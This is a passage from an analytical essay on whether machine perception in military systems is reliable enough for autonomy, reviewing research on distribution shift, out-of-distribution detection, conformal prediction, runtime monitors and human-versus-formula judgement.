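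Engineers cannot use the bound to calculate a useful error limit for modern networks. When they estimate *d* from a limited number of pictures, the theorem adds a term that grows with the flexibility of the learning method, measured by its VC dimension. For a network with a VC dimension of 10 million and a million pictures from each setting, that term is about 68. The theorem then guarantees only that the error is no more than about 6,800 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The bound is also an upper limit, not a prediction that the error will rise in a new setting, and the classifier in the example might get only 6 per cent of the snowy pictures wrong. The theorem therefore explains why a good test score gives no assurance about a new place, but experiments are needed to establish Cummings's premise that reliability falls there.

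It does explain why retraining helps. If engineers obtain some labelled pictures from the new setting and give them a weight α in training, the combined error they minimise differs from the true error in the new setting by at most (1 − α) × (½*d* + λ). With a weight of three-quarters, the 45 points of uncertainty in the example shrink to about 11. But a few hundred new pictures give an unreliable estimate of the error, so the best weight depends on how many there are and how much the settings differ. The overnight retraining of Maven's algorithms for Ukraine followed this logic, which works only after the war has begun to supply pictures.

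### How an average can hide snow

Testers may do better by including some snow in the test from the start. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow, about what Bloomberg reported for Maven in snow. On a test set in which 10 per cent of the pictures show snow, its accuracy is

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5 per cent

That looks like a good detector with a slight weakness. In a theatre of war where 80 per cent of the pictures show snow, the accuracy is

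0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 30 = 43 per cent

The testers should have reported the two conditions separately, although their arithmetic was correct and the detector has not changed. With both figures, a commander could have used a weather forecast to work out the 43 per cent, or used the detector only on clear days.

Reporting a separate score for each combination of conditions requires many labelled pictures. Six kinds of weather, four times of day, five camera angles and three sensors make 360 combinations. At 100 pictures each, testers need 36,000 labelled pictures for one type of target. Even then, a score of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Testers will skip some combinations, and these will tend to be the hardest to photograph.

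### Four kinds of change

Snow is an example of *changed conditions*, in which the same objects look different because of weather, light, or a new sensor or viewing angle. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the right answer for any given picture stays the same. It is the easiest kind of change to fix, since adding pictures taken in the new conditions to the training data is usually enough.

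The mix of objects can also change while each object looks the same as before, as with the road and the assembly area in the previous section. Anyone who knows the new mix can correct for this with the formula given there. The mix and the conditions often change together, because an army that moves to another country encounters different vehicles in different light and weather.

Objects absent from the training data are harder to deal with. A simple classifier must choose one label from a fixed list. If the list is "tank", "truck" and "car", it will label a combine harvester as one of the three. Testing does not reveal this error, because every test picture shows an object on the list. Adding harvesters to the list fixes the problem only for harvesters, and the classifier will still mislabel other unlisted objects.

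Finally, an enemy may change what the system sees with camouflage, decoys or altered signs. The taped stop sign that Cummings showed at the National Academies workshop is a civilian example, and she added that changing a single pixel can change a system's answer. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds electronic warfare to the list. It also warns that if a weapon keeps learning after deployment, an enemy who controls some of what it encounters in battle can corrupt its later behaviour. Most systems avoid this danger because they learn from a fixed set of data and then stop.

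An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for a detector's weak points. A detector might recognise a truck under 999 out of 1,000 paint schemes and so score 99.9 per cent when tested on random schemes. An opponent who finds the remaining scheme will paint every truck that way, and the detector's score in battle will be close to zero. Accuracy averaged over random cases is therefore a poor guide to accuracy against someone who chooses the cases. To find the weak scheme, the opponent needs the detector or a substitute that fails on the same cases. A substitute may not be hard to get, since Geirhos and his co-authors found in 2021 that most vision models, even ones built quite differently, tend to make mistakes on the same pictures.

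Engineers can train a network on deliberately deceptive pictures, but the same 2021 experiments suggest that the more strongly a network is trained this way, the worse it copes with ordinary random degradation. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees also cut the network's accuracy by 50 per cent. Engineers could add rotated pictures to the training set, and for overhead imagery they would have to, since vehicles seen from above can point in any direction. However, this would still prepare the network only for changes the engineers had anticipated.

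A detector can share human weaknesses and also have others that people would not think to check for. Decoys and camouflage fool people too, and armies used both long before computers. An inflatable tank, for example, is designed to deceive human observers. Tape on a stop sign can fool a detector, but a human driver would still recognize the sign.

### Human and machine vision on unusual pictures

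Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) strongly supported Cummings's premise with an experiment in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They distorted photographs in twelve ways, such as blurring, rotating or adding noise, and asked people and three well-known networks to sort them into 16 categories such as dog, chair and truck. Because the networks process a picture in a single pass, people saw each one for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise that limited further processing in the brain. The experiment collected 82,880 human answers.

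People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur, rotation and uniform noise, which covers the picture in grey grain. Under heavy noise, one network answered "bottle" to almost everything.

The researchers then trained new networks directly on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion did far better than people on it, so machines can learn to handle noise, but the skill did not carry over to distortions missing from the training. A network trained on eight distortions, with one kind of noise left out, got only 11 to 14 per cent of pictures with that noise right. Guessing would get about 6 per cent right, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70 per cent. The experiment used two kinds of noise, scattered black and white dots and grey grain,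 which do not look very different to people. The paper points out that people can recognise each other at a carnival through a shower of confetti even if they have never been in one before.

The later study, from 2021, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The best models now beat people on most of the sets. More training data improved the models more than any new design did. The early networks had learned from about a million pictures, while some of the new ones had learned from 300 million or even 940 million. People again saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so an imagery analyst who can zoom in and think for a minute might do much better.

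In 2021, people and models still made different mistakes, even where their scores were similar. Geirhos and his co-authors counted how often two observers were both right or both wrong on the same pictures, then subtracted the agreement expected by chance. (Two observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on at least 90 per cent of pictures, even if they never make the same mistake.) Models agreed closely with one another and much less with people. A second model therefore adds less protection than its accuracy suggests, because it will often repeat the first one's error. A person of equal accuracy would catch more of these errors, which is a better reason to keep an analyst beside the machine than any claim that the analyst sees better.

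The 2021 result has an obvious weakness. Models now learn from huge collections of web pictures, such as LAION, which already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed ones. A model may therefore do well on blurred photographs because it has seen blur in training, rather than because it has become better at handling unfamiliar images. To separate these explanations, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented six distortions so artificial that they should hardly occur on the web. One builds the whole image out of small pictures of other things, like the tiles of a mosaic, and another replaces the image with bent vertical lines. The researchers tested 58 models, and 19 students who had two and a half seconds to look at each picture.

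Most models did much worse on these pictures than on the old test, but the best ones matched or beat the best students. This is direct evidence against a strong form of the premise, because some models now handle distortions that were almost certainly absent from their training at least as well as people who have had enough time to look carefully.

The spread between models matters almost as much for a buyer. The scores of nine models trained on the same web collection had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on the older tests and about 27 on the new distortions. Two products with similar scores on a standard test can therefore score very differently on something new. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose chatbots of the time, also performed poorly, but newer models have long since replaced them.

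Results of this kind depend on how the test images are chosen. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 experiment that cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At that point, a tiny further crop lowered human recognition by 71 percentage points on average, and machine recognition by only 14. The experimenters concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked, but they had chosen the crops based on where people failed. When other researchers had a machine choose the crops, machine recognition dropped by a fairly large amount and human recognition by a small one. Li and colleagues tried to make their comparison fair by setting the strongest level of each distortion at the point where either people or a standard model could do no better than guess. Even so, a different set of six distortions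 might have changed whether people or machines performed better.

All three experiments used everyday photographs rather than aerial, infrared or radar images. The object was usually large and in the middle, and there were only 16 categories to choose from. A model trained on images from the web has seen thousands of blurred photographs of dogs, but presumably far fewer infrared pictures of armoured vehicles under netting. Two other cases are closer to the military problem. The success rate of Maven's models fell when they moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, and the Air Force program did badly after a change of sensor. Both cases involved older software, however, and neither report gives the details of a proper experiment. The laboratory results show that a drop of that size is not inevitable, but not that anyone has prevented one in a military system.

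### ARC-AGI-3 and learning new rules

All these experiments made the pictures strange while keeping the task the same. A system may also have to work out what is going on when nobody has explained the rules, which is closer to what Cummings called knowledge and expertise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built to test this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Without instructions, the player has to discover by experiment what the moves do and what counts as winning, and then win in as few moves as possible. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept most of the games secret.

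The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The score for each level is the number of moves a capable human needed, divided by the number the machine needed, and then squared. A machine that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. A model would score about the same if it finished only the first of five levels in one game out of thirteen, as efficiently as a human, so the leading models were making almost no progress.

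Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes each picture to the model and keeps its notes between moves. With a second harness, which used OpenAI's methods for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long sessions, it scored 99.9 per cent. In one run with this second harness, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

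The choice of harness greatly affects the score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tripled its score with the same two kinds of help. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the 99.9 per cent relies on software that rival developers cannot use. That is a fair objection to comparing it with other companies' scores, but it does not apply to the 62.7 per cent, which is the figure to compare with the 0.5 per cent of March.

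A more serious doubt is how new the games were to the model. The foundation believes that companies' models had absorbed its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. It noticed Google's Gemini 3 using the tests' colour code, which was not in the prompt. *LAION-C* raises the same problem about pictures. The secret games were deliberately made different from the published ones, which makes memorising them much harder, but the score alone cannot rule out that OpenAI trained the model on many games of a similar style. Even so, the rise is too large to dismiss. A machine can now work out an unfamiliar set of rules and act on them efficiently.

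Very little of this carries over to a drone's camera, because the designers deliberately removed the perceptual problem. Every cell in the grid has exactly one of 16 colours, with no fog, glare or sensor noise that could turn one colour into another. Nothing moves until the player does, and some games have an undo key. Astra showed that it could reason well about a world it perceived perfectly, but the rule about autonomy concerns systems that may misperceive the world and then reason well from that mistake.

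Astra's method of learning is also a problem for weapons. Astra learned how the games worked by trying moves and watching the results, but a weapon cannot fire at vehicles to find out which are tanks. A reconnaissance drone can experiment more, since it can fly round for a second look, so the ARC-AGI-3 result is more encouraging for that task.

The 62.7 per cent run cost $26,098, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games in the set, most of it presumably for computing in large data centres. A small drone cannot carry the hardware to run such a model, and it cannot connect to one remotely if the enemy has jammed its radio. The games also lack opponents who try to deceive the player. Some contain guards and patrols, but these follow fixed rules. ARC Prize itself says that the games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

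Cummings puts machines at the bottom of her scale from skills to expertise because they reason badly when no rule fits. That part of her argument now looks much weaker than it did in 2017, but because of these limits, the result leaves her condition about sensors almost unchanged.

### How much of the premise survives

In 2017 Cummings called data-driven algorithms "inherently brittle" and wrote that they "cannot generalize" and can consider only the measurable variables that designers identified early on. She cited a work from 1997, and the point about variables describes the hand-written decision software of that time better than it describes a neural network, which derives its own features from examples. Taken literally, "cannot generalize" was too strong even in 2017, because a network that correctly labels photographs it has never seen is generalising, if only to more photographs of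 the same kind. *LAION-C* and ARC-AGI-3 have since shown the literal claim to be false.

Her more careful claim, that nothing guarantees a learning system will detect a new pattern, still holds. The bound shows why testing in the old setting cannot guarantee this. The loss can be large, as when performance fell from above 70 per cent to about 12 per cent on an unfamiliar kind of noise. Nothing guarantees that people will detect a new pattern either, so comparing these systems with human judgement requires separate evidence.

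So premise 2 needs rewording. Reliability in a new situation is unknown until someone measures it. It may fall a great deal or hardly at all, and a good score in familiar conditions does not predict which. This claim is weaker than Cummings's, but it still supports her rule, because a system should not act alone when nobody knows how reliable it is.

The rewording also exposes a practical problem that was less pressing in 2017, when engineers could more easily list their systems' training data. Li and colleagues could not prove that their pictures were new to the models, so they relied on indirect signs: a search of the web collection for similar pictures, the models' lower scores, and a statistical measure of the distance between the two sets of pictures. A military buyer has even less evidence if its supplier starts from a model trained on the web and will not disclose the training data.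 The buyer then cannot tell which situations are new to the system, and so cannot choose the conditions in which to test it.

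## Whether a machine can tell when its own perception is unreliable

If a buyer cannot list in advance which situations are new to a system, the system has to signal them as they come up. Cummings's fourth premise, that a human can intervene in the decision in time to affect it, depends on such a signal because one person cannot check every object the software processes.

### Chow's rule

Engineers call a system's refusal to decide *abstention*. The system usually refers the case to a human, though a weapon can also abstain by not firing. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should do this, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out his rule for a choice between two answers. Let an error cost 1 and a referral cost *c*. A machine that is right with probability *p* incurs an average cost of 1 − *p* if it acts and *c* if it refers. It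 should therefore act only when

*p* > 1 − *c*

If a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, the machine should act only when its confidence is above 90 per cent. If wrongly striking a vehicle is a thousand times as bad as interrupting an analyst, the threshold rises to 99.9 per cent. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which *c*, the penalty for a referral, varies from case to case. This suits military use, since a referral does little harm when the truck is parked and a great deal when a missile will arrive in ten seconds.

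The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a program assigns 91 per cent confidence to its identification of each of 1,000 vehicles but is right about only 25 per cent of them, roughly the gap in the Air Force test. If a referral does a tenth as much harm as an error, the rule allows the program to act on all 1,000, and it makes 750 errors. Referring every vehicle would do as much harm as 100 errors, so acting on them does seven and a half times as much harm.

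*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. The actual requirement is slightly weaker, because the score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80 per cent, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88 or 96 per cent.

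### Confidence scores and agreement between models

The simplest method is to refer every case in which the program's confidence is below a threshold. This method relies on confidence falling when accuracy falls.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested this on two small models that answer questions about pictures in words. The models had to name the dish in 100 photographs, choosing from four options each time, and were tested again after the photographs were degraded in six ways. Blur, compression, glare, tilting and lost resolution did fairly little harm. But in severe darkness, one model's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, while its average stated confidence stayed at 87 per cent. A confidence threshold of 80 per cent would have accepted nearly all of those answers.

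Software can also read the probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer. In most conditions this probability was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 90 per cent of the time. In severe darkness this dropped to 62 per cent, which may be no better than chance given the number of pictures. Some of the good results also rest on very few wrong answers, because a model that gets 99 pictures out of 100 right supplies only one to detect. The experiment was small, and Ferdous darkened the pictures with software, but a signal that becomes this unreliable in severe darkness is a poor basis for autonomy at night.

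Better training might make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to give separate confidence scores for what it saw and for how it reasoned. The distinction matters because when models were confidently wrong, the main cause was misreading visual details or describing ones that did not exist. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that the scores have little to do with the model's work on the particular picture. When the researchers varied what the model wrote before giving the scores, the vision score of a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, hardly changed in about 64 to 73 per cent of cases before the new training and 70 to 79 per cent after it.

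Image classifiers do better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that older classifiers became extremely overconfident as the pictures grew harder, whereas current ones stayed well calibrated, and their calibration error even fell on some unfamiliar pictures. But a falling calibration error does not prove that confidence responded to the change. A model that is 80 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time becomes perfectly calibrated if its accuracy drops to 80 per cent and its confidence stays the same. This may explain part of the improvement, since at least one of the current models was underconfident. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence because it causes needless referrals instead of wrong strikes.

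Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points, run each picture through all of them, and refer it if they disagree. This method assumes that the networks will make different mistakes about unfamiliar things. Geirhos and his colleagues found that most of the models they tested made mistakes on the same pictures, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Such networks disagree because several formulas fit their training data. As the data grow, the formulas converge, and the networks come to agree even about objects that none of them has seen. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which used a range of plausible final layers in place of separate networks, more training data made unfamiliar objects harder to detect.

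### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can instead measure how closely a new picture resembles the training pictures, whatever label the classifier gives it. The classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it assigns a label. The monitor stores the features of the training pictures, measures how far the new picture's features are from them, and raises an alarm if the distance is too great. This method relies on the assumption that unfamiliar objects will produce unfamiliar features.

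Unfamiliar objects often do not produce features distinct from those of familiar ones, because a network learns only the features that help it separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features largely overlapped, and measuring the distance between features identified the dogs as unfamiliar barely better than chance.

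Low confidence is not a reliable sign that a picture is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues set a low-confidence alarm to pass 95 per cent of familiar pictures, and on average it also passed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 vehicles on a road were of unfamiliar types, the alarm would flag about 40 of them along with 495 familiar ones, and the machine would decide the other 60 or so unfamiliar cases alone.

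Giving the classifier an extra label for "anything else" does not reliably catch unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger models trained on more data do better, but even the largest one tested left some unfamiliar pictures that no method based on its features could have separated from familiar ones.

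A detector that searches a whole scene can fail earlier than this. It first marks the places where it finds an object, then gives each object a score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual tests ignore unknown objects that the detector never marks. These objects have no score, so they cannot set off an alarm.

Alarms can also be far too frequent. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes fifty instances of a model that classified radar images of military vehicles. The researchers set a distance alarm to flag about 1 per cent of images like those used in training, then tried it in four of the instances on the same 1,345 simulated images. One instance flagged 48 per cent and another 92 per cent, although the fifty instances on average classified these images very well. Most of the alarms were therefore probably needless, and their number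 depended on which instance was running.

Some of these failures may be unavoidable. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues define detection as learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that this is impossible in several settings, including one where familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap and others where they do not. In the longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but they also prove that detection is learnable under some practical conditions, such as when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style.

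Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection can be learned if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by a gap of at least some fixed size. A difference without such a gap is not enough, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two. They suggest that practical methods may do well on standard tests because real data are easier than the worst case the theorems allow for. In war, the enemy has a reason to supply the worst case. A good decoy is designed to close the gap, and if its image is identical to that of a real tank, no method that uses only the image can tell them apart.

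### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. To get a 90 per cent guarantee, engineers run the classifier on 999 labelled pictures it was not trained on. Each picture's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. The engineers take the 900th smallest score, say 0.7. For each new picture, the system then lists every label that would score 0.7 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 30 per cent. If the classifier gives 55 per cent to "tank", 35 to "truck" and 10 to "car", the list is "tank or truck", and the system refers the case. If it gives 95 per cent to "tank", the list has one entry, and the system can act.

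The guarantee holds because a new picture from the same source as the 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking of scores. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the list contains the correct label. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad one will produce long lists.

The proof depends entirely on the assumption that the data come "from the same source". *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations of this assumption are common and that the lists can then be misleading. A novel situation violates it, so the guarantee no longer holds in exactly the cases where the rule about autonomy needs a signal.

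Even in familiar conditions, the guarantee limits only the overall error rate, so errors can be concentrated in the pictures on which the machine acts or in one type of object. Suppose the guarantee permits 100 errors in 1,000 pictures, and the machine acts only on the 500 pictures that get a list with one label. If the other 500 get a list with every label, those lists are never wrong, so all 100 errors can fall among the pictures on which the machine acts, and 20 per cent of its actions would be mistakes. Similarly, if ambulances make up 5 per cent of the calibration pictures, the lists can omit the right answer for every ambulance and still be right 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee can therefore fail when the mix of objects changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this with medical images. The guarantee held on the original test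 pictures but failed when the researchers changed only the proportions of the labels.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the next few months, and tested them on later data from the pandemic. Each classifier gave lists of possible answers that were supposed to contain the right one 90 per cent of the time. In the later data, the lists did so between 12 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Standard tests for a change in the data raised an alarm for all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to how far this rate fell. These were business records, not pictures, but a commander could face the same difficulty, because an alarm that goes off whenever the data change does not show whether the system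 has become less reliable.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests one repair, an adaptive method that kept its guarantee in most of 100 test environments, while the standard method failed in a significant number of them. The environments were new mixtures of 26 known groups of pictures, so the method helps when the mix of familiar vehicles changes, but not when a vehicle belongs to none of the known groups.

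### Learning to defer

All the methods so far estimate only the machine's reliability, but a referral makes sense only if the human is likely to do better. In *learning to defer*, engineers also collect the human's answers to the training pictures. They then train the system to choose, for each picture, whether to answer or pass it to the human.

Chow's rule compares the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from referring the decision to a human, which here includes both the human's time and the human's chance of error. Suppose the machine is 85 per cent likely to be right, an error counts as a loss of 1, and the human's time counts as a loss of 0.05. If the human would be right 95 per cent of the time, the expected loss from referring is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, which is less than the 0.15 from acting, so the machine should refer. If the human would be right only 88 per cent of the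 time, the expected loss from referring is 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17, so the machine should act despite its 15 per cent chance of error.

The method assumes that the human will do as well on new cases as on the recorded ones. No record exists of how either the human or the machine performs in a novel situation.

### Drones that lower their own autonomy

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposed a design that uses several of these signals in drones that search a river for people in trouble. The software would run each picture through the network several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and measure how much the answers vary. It would also compare the current weather, light and terrain with those in the training pictures. If either check gave a bad result, the drone would treat its vision as unreliable.

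The drone's response to a possible victim depends on its confidence in the sighting and on whether its vision counts as reliable. If its confidence is above a threshold and its vision counts as reliable, it starts tracking the person and informs the operator (level 7 on the ten-level scale). If its confidence is the same but its vision counts as unreliable, it asks for permission first (level 5). If its confidence is somewhat lower, it sends a low-priority alert and continues its current task. In the paper's example, a drone has a confidence of 0.43 that it has seen a person in the snow, just above the threshold of 0.4. Because its training data contained too little snow, it asks for permission, and the operator can confirm the sighting, reject it or request more pictures.

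This comes close to putting Cummings's rule into practice, but the paper reports no test of the complete system. The group had built some parts, including a weather classifier, and left testing the thresholds and integrating the system to later work. The design also has a gap. If several drones raise alerts at once and the operator cannot keep up, the waiting drones act autonomously. Snow tends to affect all the drones at once, so those waiting would regain their autonomy when their vision was worst.

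Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled a military version. In their simulation, a planner and a decision-support program assess whether a cyber attack on an air-defence network would do too much harm to civilians. The authority delegated to the program changes at a rate of

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At their starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the rate is 0.18, so authority rises. In the simulation it rose for about the first half hour, then trust collapsed and authority fell steeply. Maathuis and Cools assumed all the numbers, so the result is an illustration, not evidence about real teams. The formula also departs from Cummings's rule, under which no amount of trust would make up for perceiving almost nothing. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, full trust adds 0.45 to the rate, while the greatest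 possible uncertainty subtracts only 0.25. A program that its operator trusted completely could therefore keep gaining authority while perceiving almost nothing, until the trust wore off.

### Monitors that do not interpret the picture

Any of these alarms can be wrong, and most of them depend on the network whose perception is in doubt. A second network to check the first would also need checking. Engineers can avoid this regress with instruments that do not rely on machine learning. A light meter measures brightness, a satellite receiver gives the position, and a self-test can detect that a camera has stopped sending new frames.

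Ferdous recommends a check of this kind, applied to the image before it reaches the model, and it would have caught the failure in the dark. The better of the two models was right 92 per cent of the time at 30 per cent of normal brightness, but 22 per cent of the time at 15 per cent. A rule that switched the model off below 30 per cent would work without identifying what was in the picture. *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality?* (2023) describes a similar safeguard from an air-taxi project, which developed a monitor of operating conditions for a camera system that detects people at landing sites.

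A monitor can also watch how the machine behaves. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, built one that looks for erratic control signals in a drone's flight. It uses a learned model that does not interpret the scene. In a set of more than 5,000 simulated flights, they report that up to 96 per cent of its alarms were correct and that it detected up to 93 per cent of the uncertain behaviour. But at most 89 per cent of the unsafe moments involved such behaviour. In the rest, the drone was steering steadily, so the monitor had nothing to detect. It would also miss the error if a drone confidently mistook an ambulance for a troop carrier, because the drone would still fly steadily.

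The value of an alarm depends on what the machine does in response. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compared two responses to a drone failure over a populated area: opening a parachute, and using cameras to find a safe landing place while monitors checked the drone's vision. The second appeared to be much safer, so ending the flight immediately is not always the cautious choice. A strike drone usually has an easier option because it can hold fire, but an air-defence gun that holds fire may let the missile through.

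Simple instruments respond only to conditions that someone has listed in advance, and someone has to find the right cut-offs by testing. Some are also less independent of the detector than they look. The weather classifier that Abraham and colleagues built is itself a learned model that works from video, so snow that hides a person from the detector may also confuse the classifier. An enemy can jam or falsify satellite positioning. An unfamiliar vehicle or an inflatable tank, seen in good light at an approved location by a working camera, will not set off any of these instruments.

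## When human judgement under uncertainty is better, and when it is not

When a machine detects that it cannot handle a case reliably and refers it to a person, the referral helps only if the person then decides better than the machine would have. This is Cummings's third premise, and the most disputed of the four. Cummings argued in 2014 that when a situation is too vague for rules, people can still use induction, judgement and intuition, which computers could not yet reproduce. She may be right about some decisions, but a large body of research on experts suggests otherwise.

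### Risk, uncertainty and the cost of a mistake

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk* from *uncertainty*. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, some of the outcomes or probabilities are unknown. An officer who knows the tank detector's error rates and what share of the traffic is tanks is deciding under risk. If refugees may have joined the traffic and nobody has counted them, the officer is deciding under uncertainty.

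Cummings's definition of uncertainty covers both. Premise 3 is worth debating only for the second, because nobody would prefer an officer's intuition to a correct calculation.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, borrow another distinction from economics, between *prediction*, which is filling in missing information, and *judgement*, which is deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Recognising a truck in a picture is a prediction, even though it isn't about the future. Deciding how bad it would be to destroy the wrong truck is a judgement. Chow's rule needs both, because *p*, the probability of being right, is a prediction and *c*, how bad a referral is compared with an error, is a judgement.

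Suppose two commanders agree that a truck is 90 per cent likely to be carrying rockets. One thinks that hitting an innocent truck is 5 times as bad as letting a rocket truck go, and the other thinks it is 20 times as bad. If that ratio is *k*, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The first commander's threshold is 83 per cent and the second's is 95 per cent, so at 90 per cent only the first fires. A better camera might change that figure, but it cannot determine which *k* is right.

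Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement can be defined in advance | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Judgement is difficult | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

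"Matching Machine Autonomy to Perceptual Reliability in Military Systems" lists targeting errors as a danger of automating a weapon that has a clear goal but poor data, since it may fire on civilians or friendly troops. The paper does not claim that people have an advantage in this case, and a person with the same poor data would also be guessing. It gives people the advantage only when the data are poor and the judgement is also difficult.

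Premise 3 therefore contains two claims. The first is that people should decide how bad a mistake would be. This hardly needs evidence, since the values at stake are theirs, and commanders can often do so in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if someone can specify precisely when to take an action, one judgement will cover many cases. The second claim is that people are better than machines at working out what is in front of them when the evidence is poor. This claim is empirical, and Cummings's argument depends on it whenever a machine hands over a case because its perception is unreliable.

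### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained clinicians with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas nearly always did as well or better.

Later and much larger reviews supported his conclusion. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found the formal method almost always equal or superior. Grove, Zald and colleagues put its average advantage at about 10 per cent in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis from 2000. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in many of the others there was little difference between the two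 methods.

Part of the reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same case, whereas a tired expert may give a vivid detail too much weight. Staff in a targeting cell would be prone to the same error.

In these studies, however, the expert and the formula both received information that somebody had already collected, such as test results, life histories and interviewers' ratings, so the formula was not tested on direct observation of patients. The studies are good evidence that machines should combine reports from several sensors once each report is in usable form, but almost no evidence about whether people or machines are better at interpreting a blurred picture. The reviews also covered health and human behaviour, where no adversary was trying to hide what was being judged.

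Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks, but someone knows that he broke his leg this morning. That person should ignore the prediction, because the formula has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to have appeared in its data. Before one strike, the US military missed a note recording that a building was a school, which was the same kind of rare but decisive information.

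But people see too many broken legs. Suppose a formula answers yes or no and gets 80 of 100 cases right, and two of its 20 errors involve a real broken leg. A person who overrules it in just those two cases raises the score to 82. A person who sees broken legs in 20 cases overrules it in the same two and in 18 ordinary ones. The formula had about 15 of those 18 right, so the score falls to about 70.

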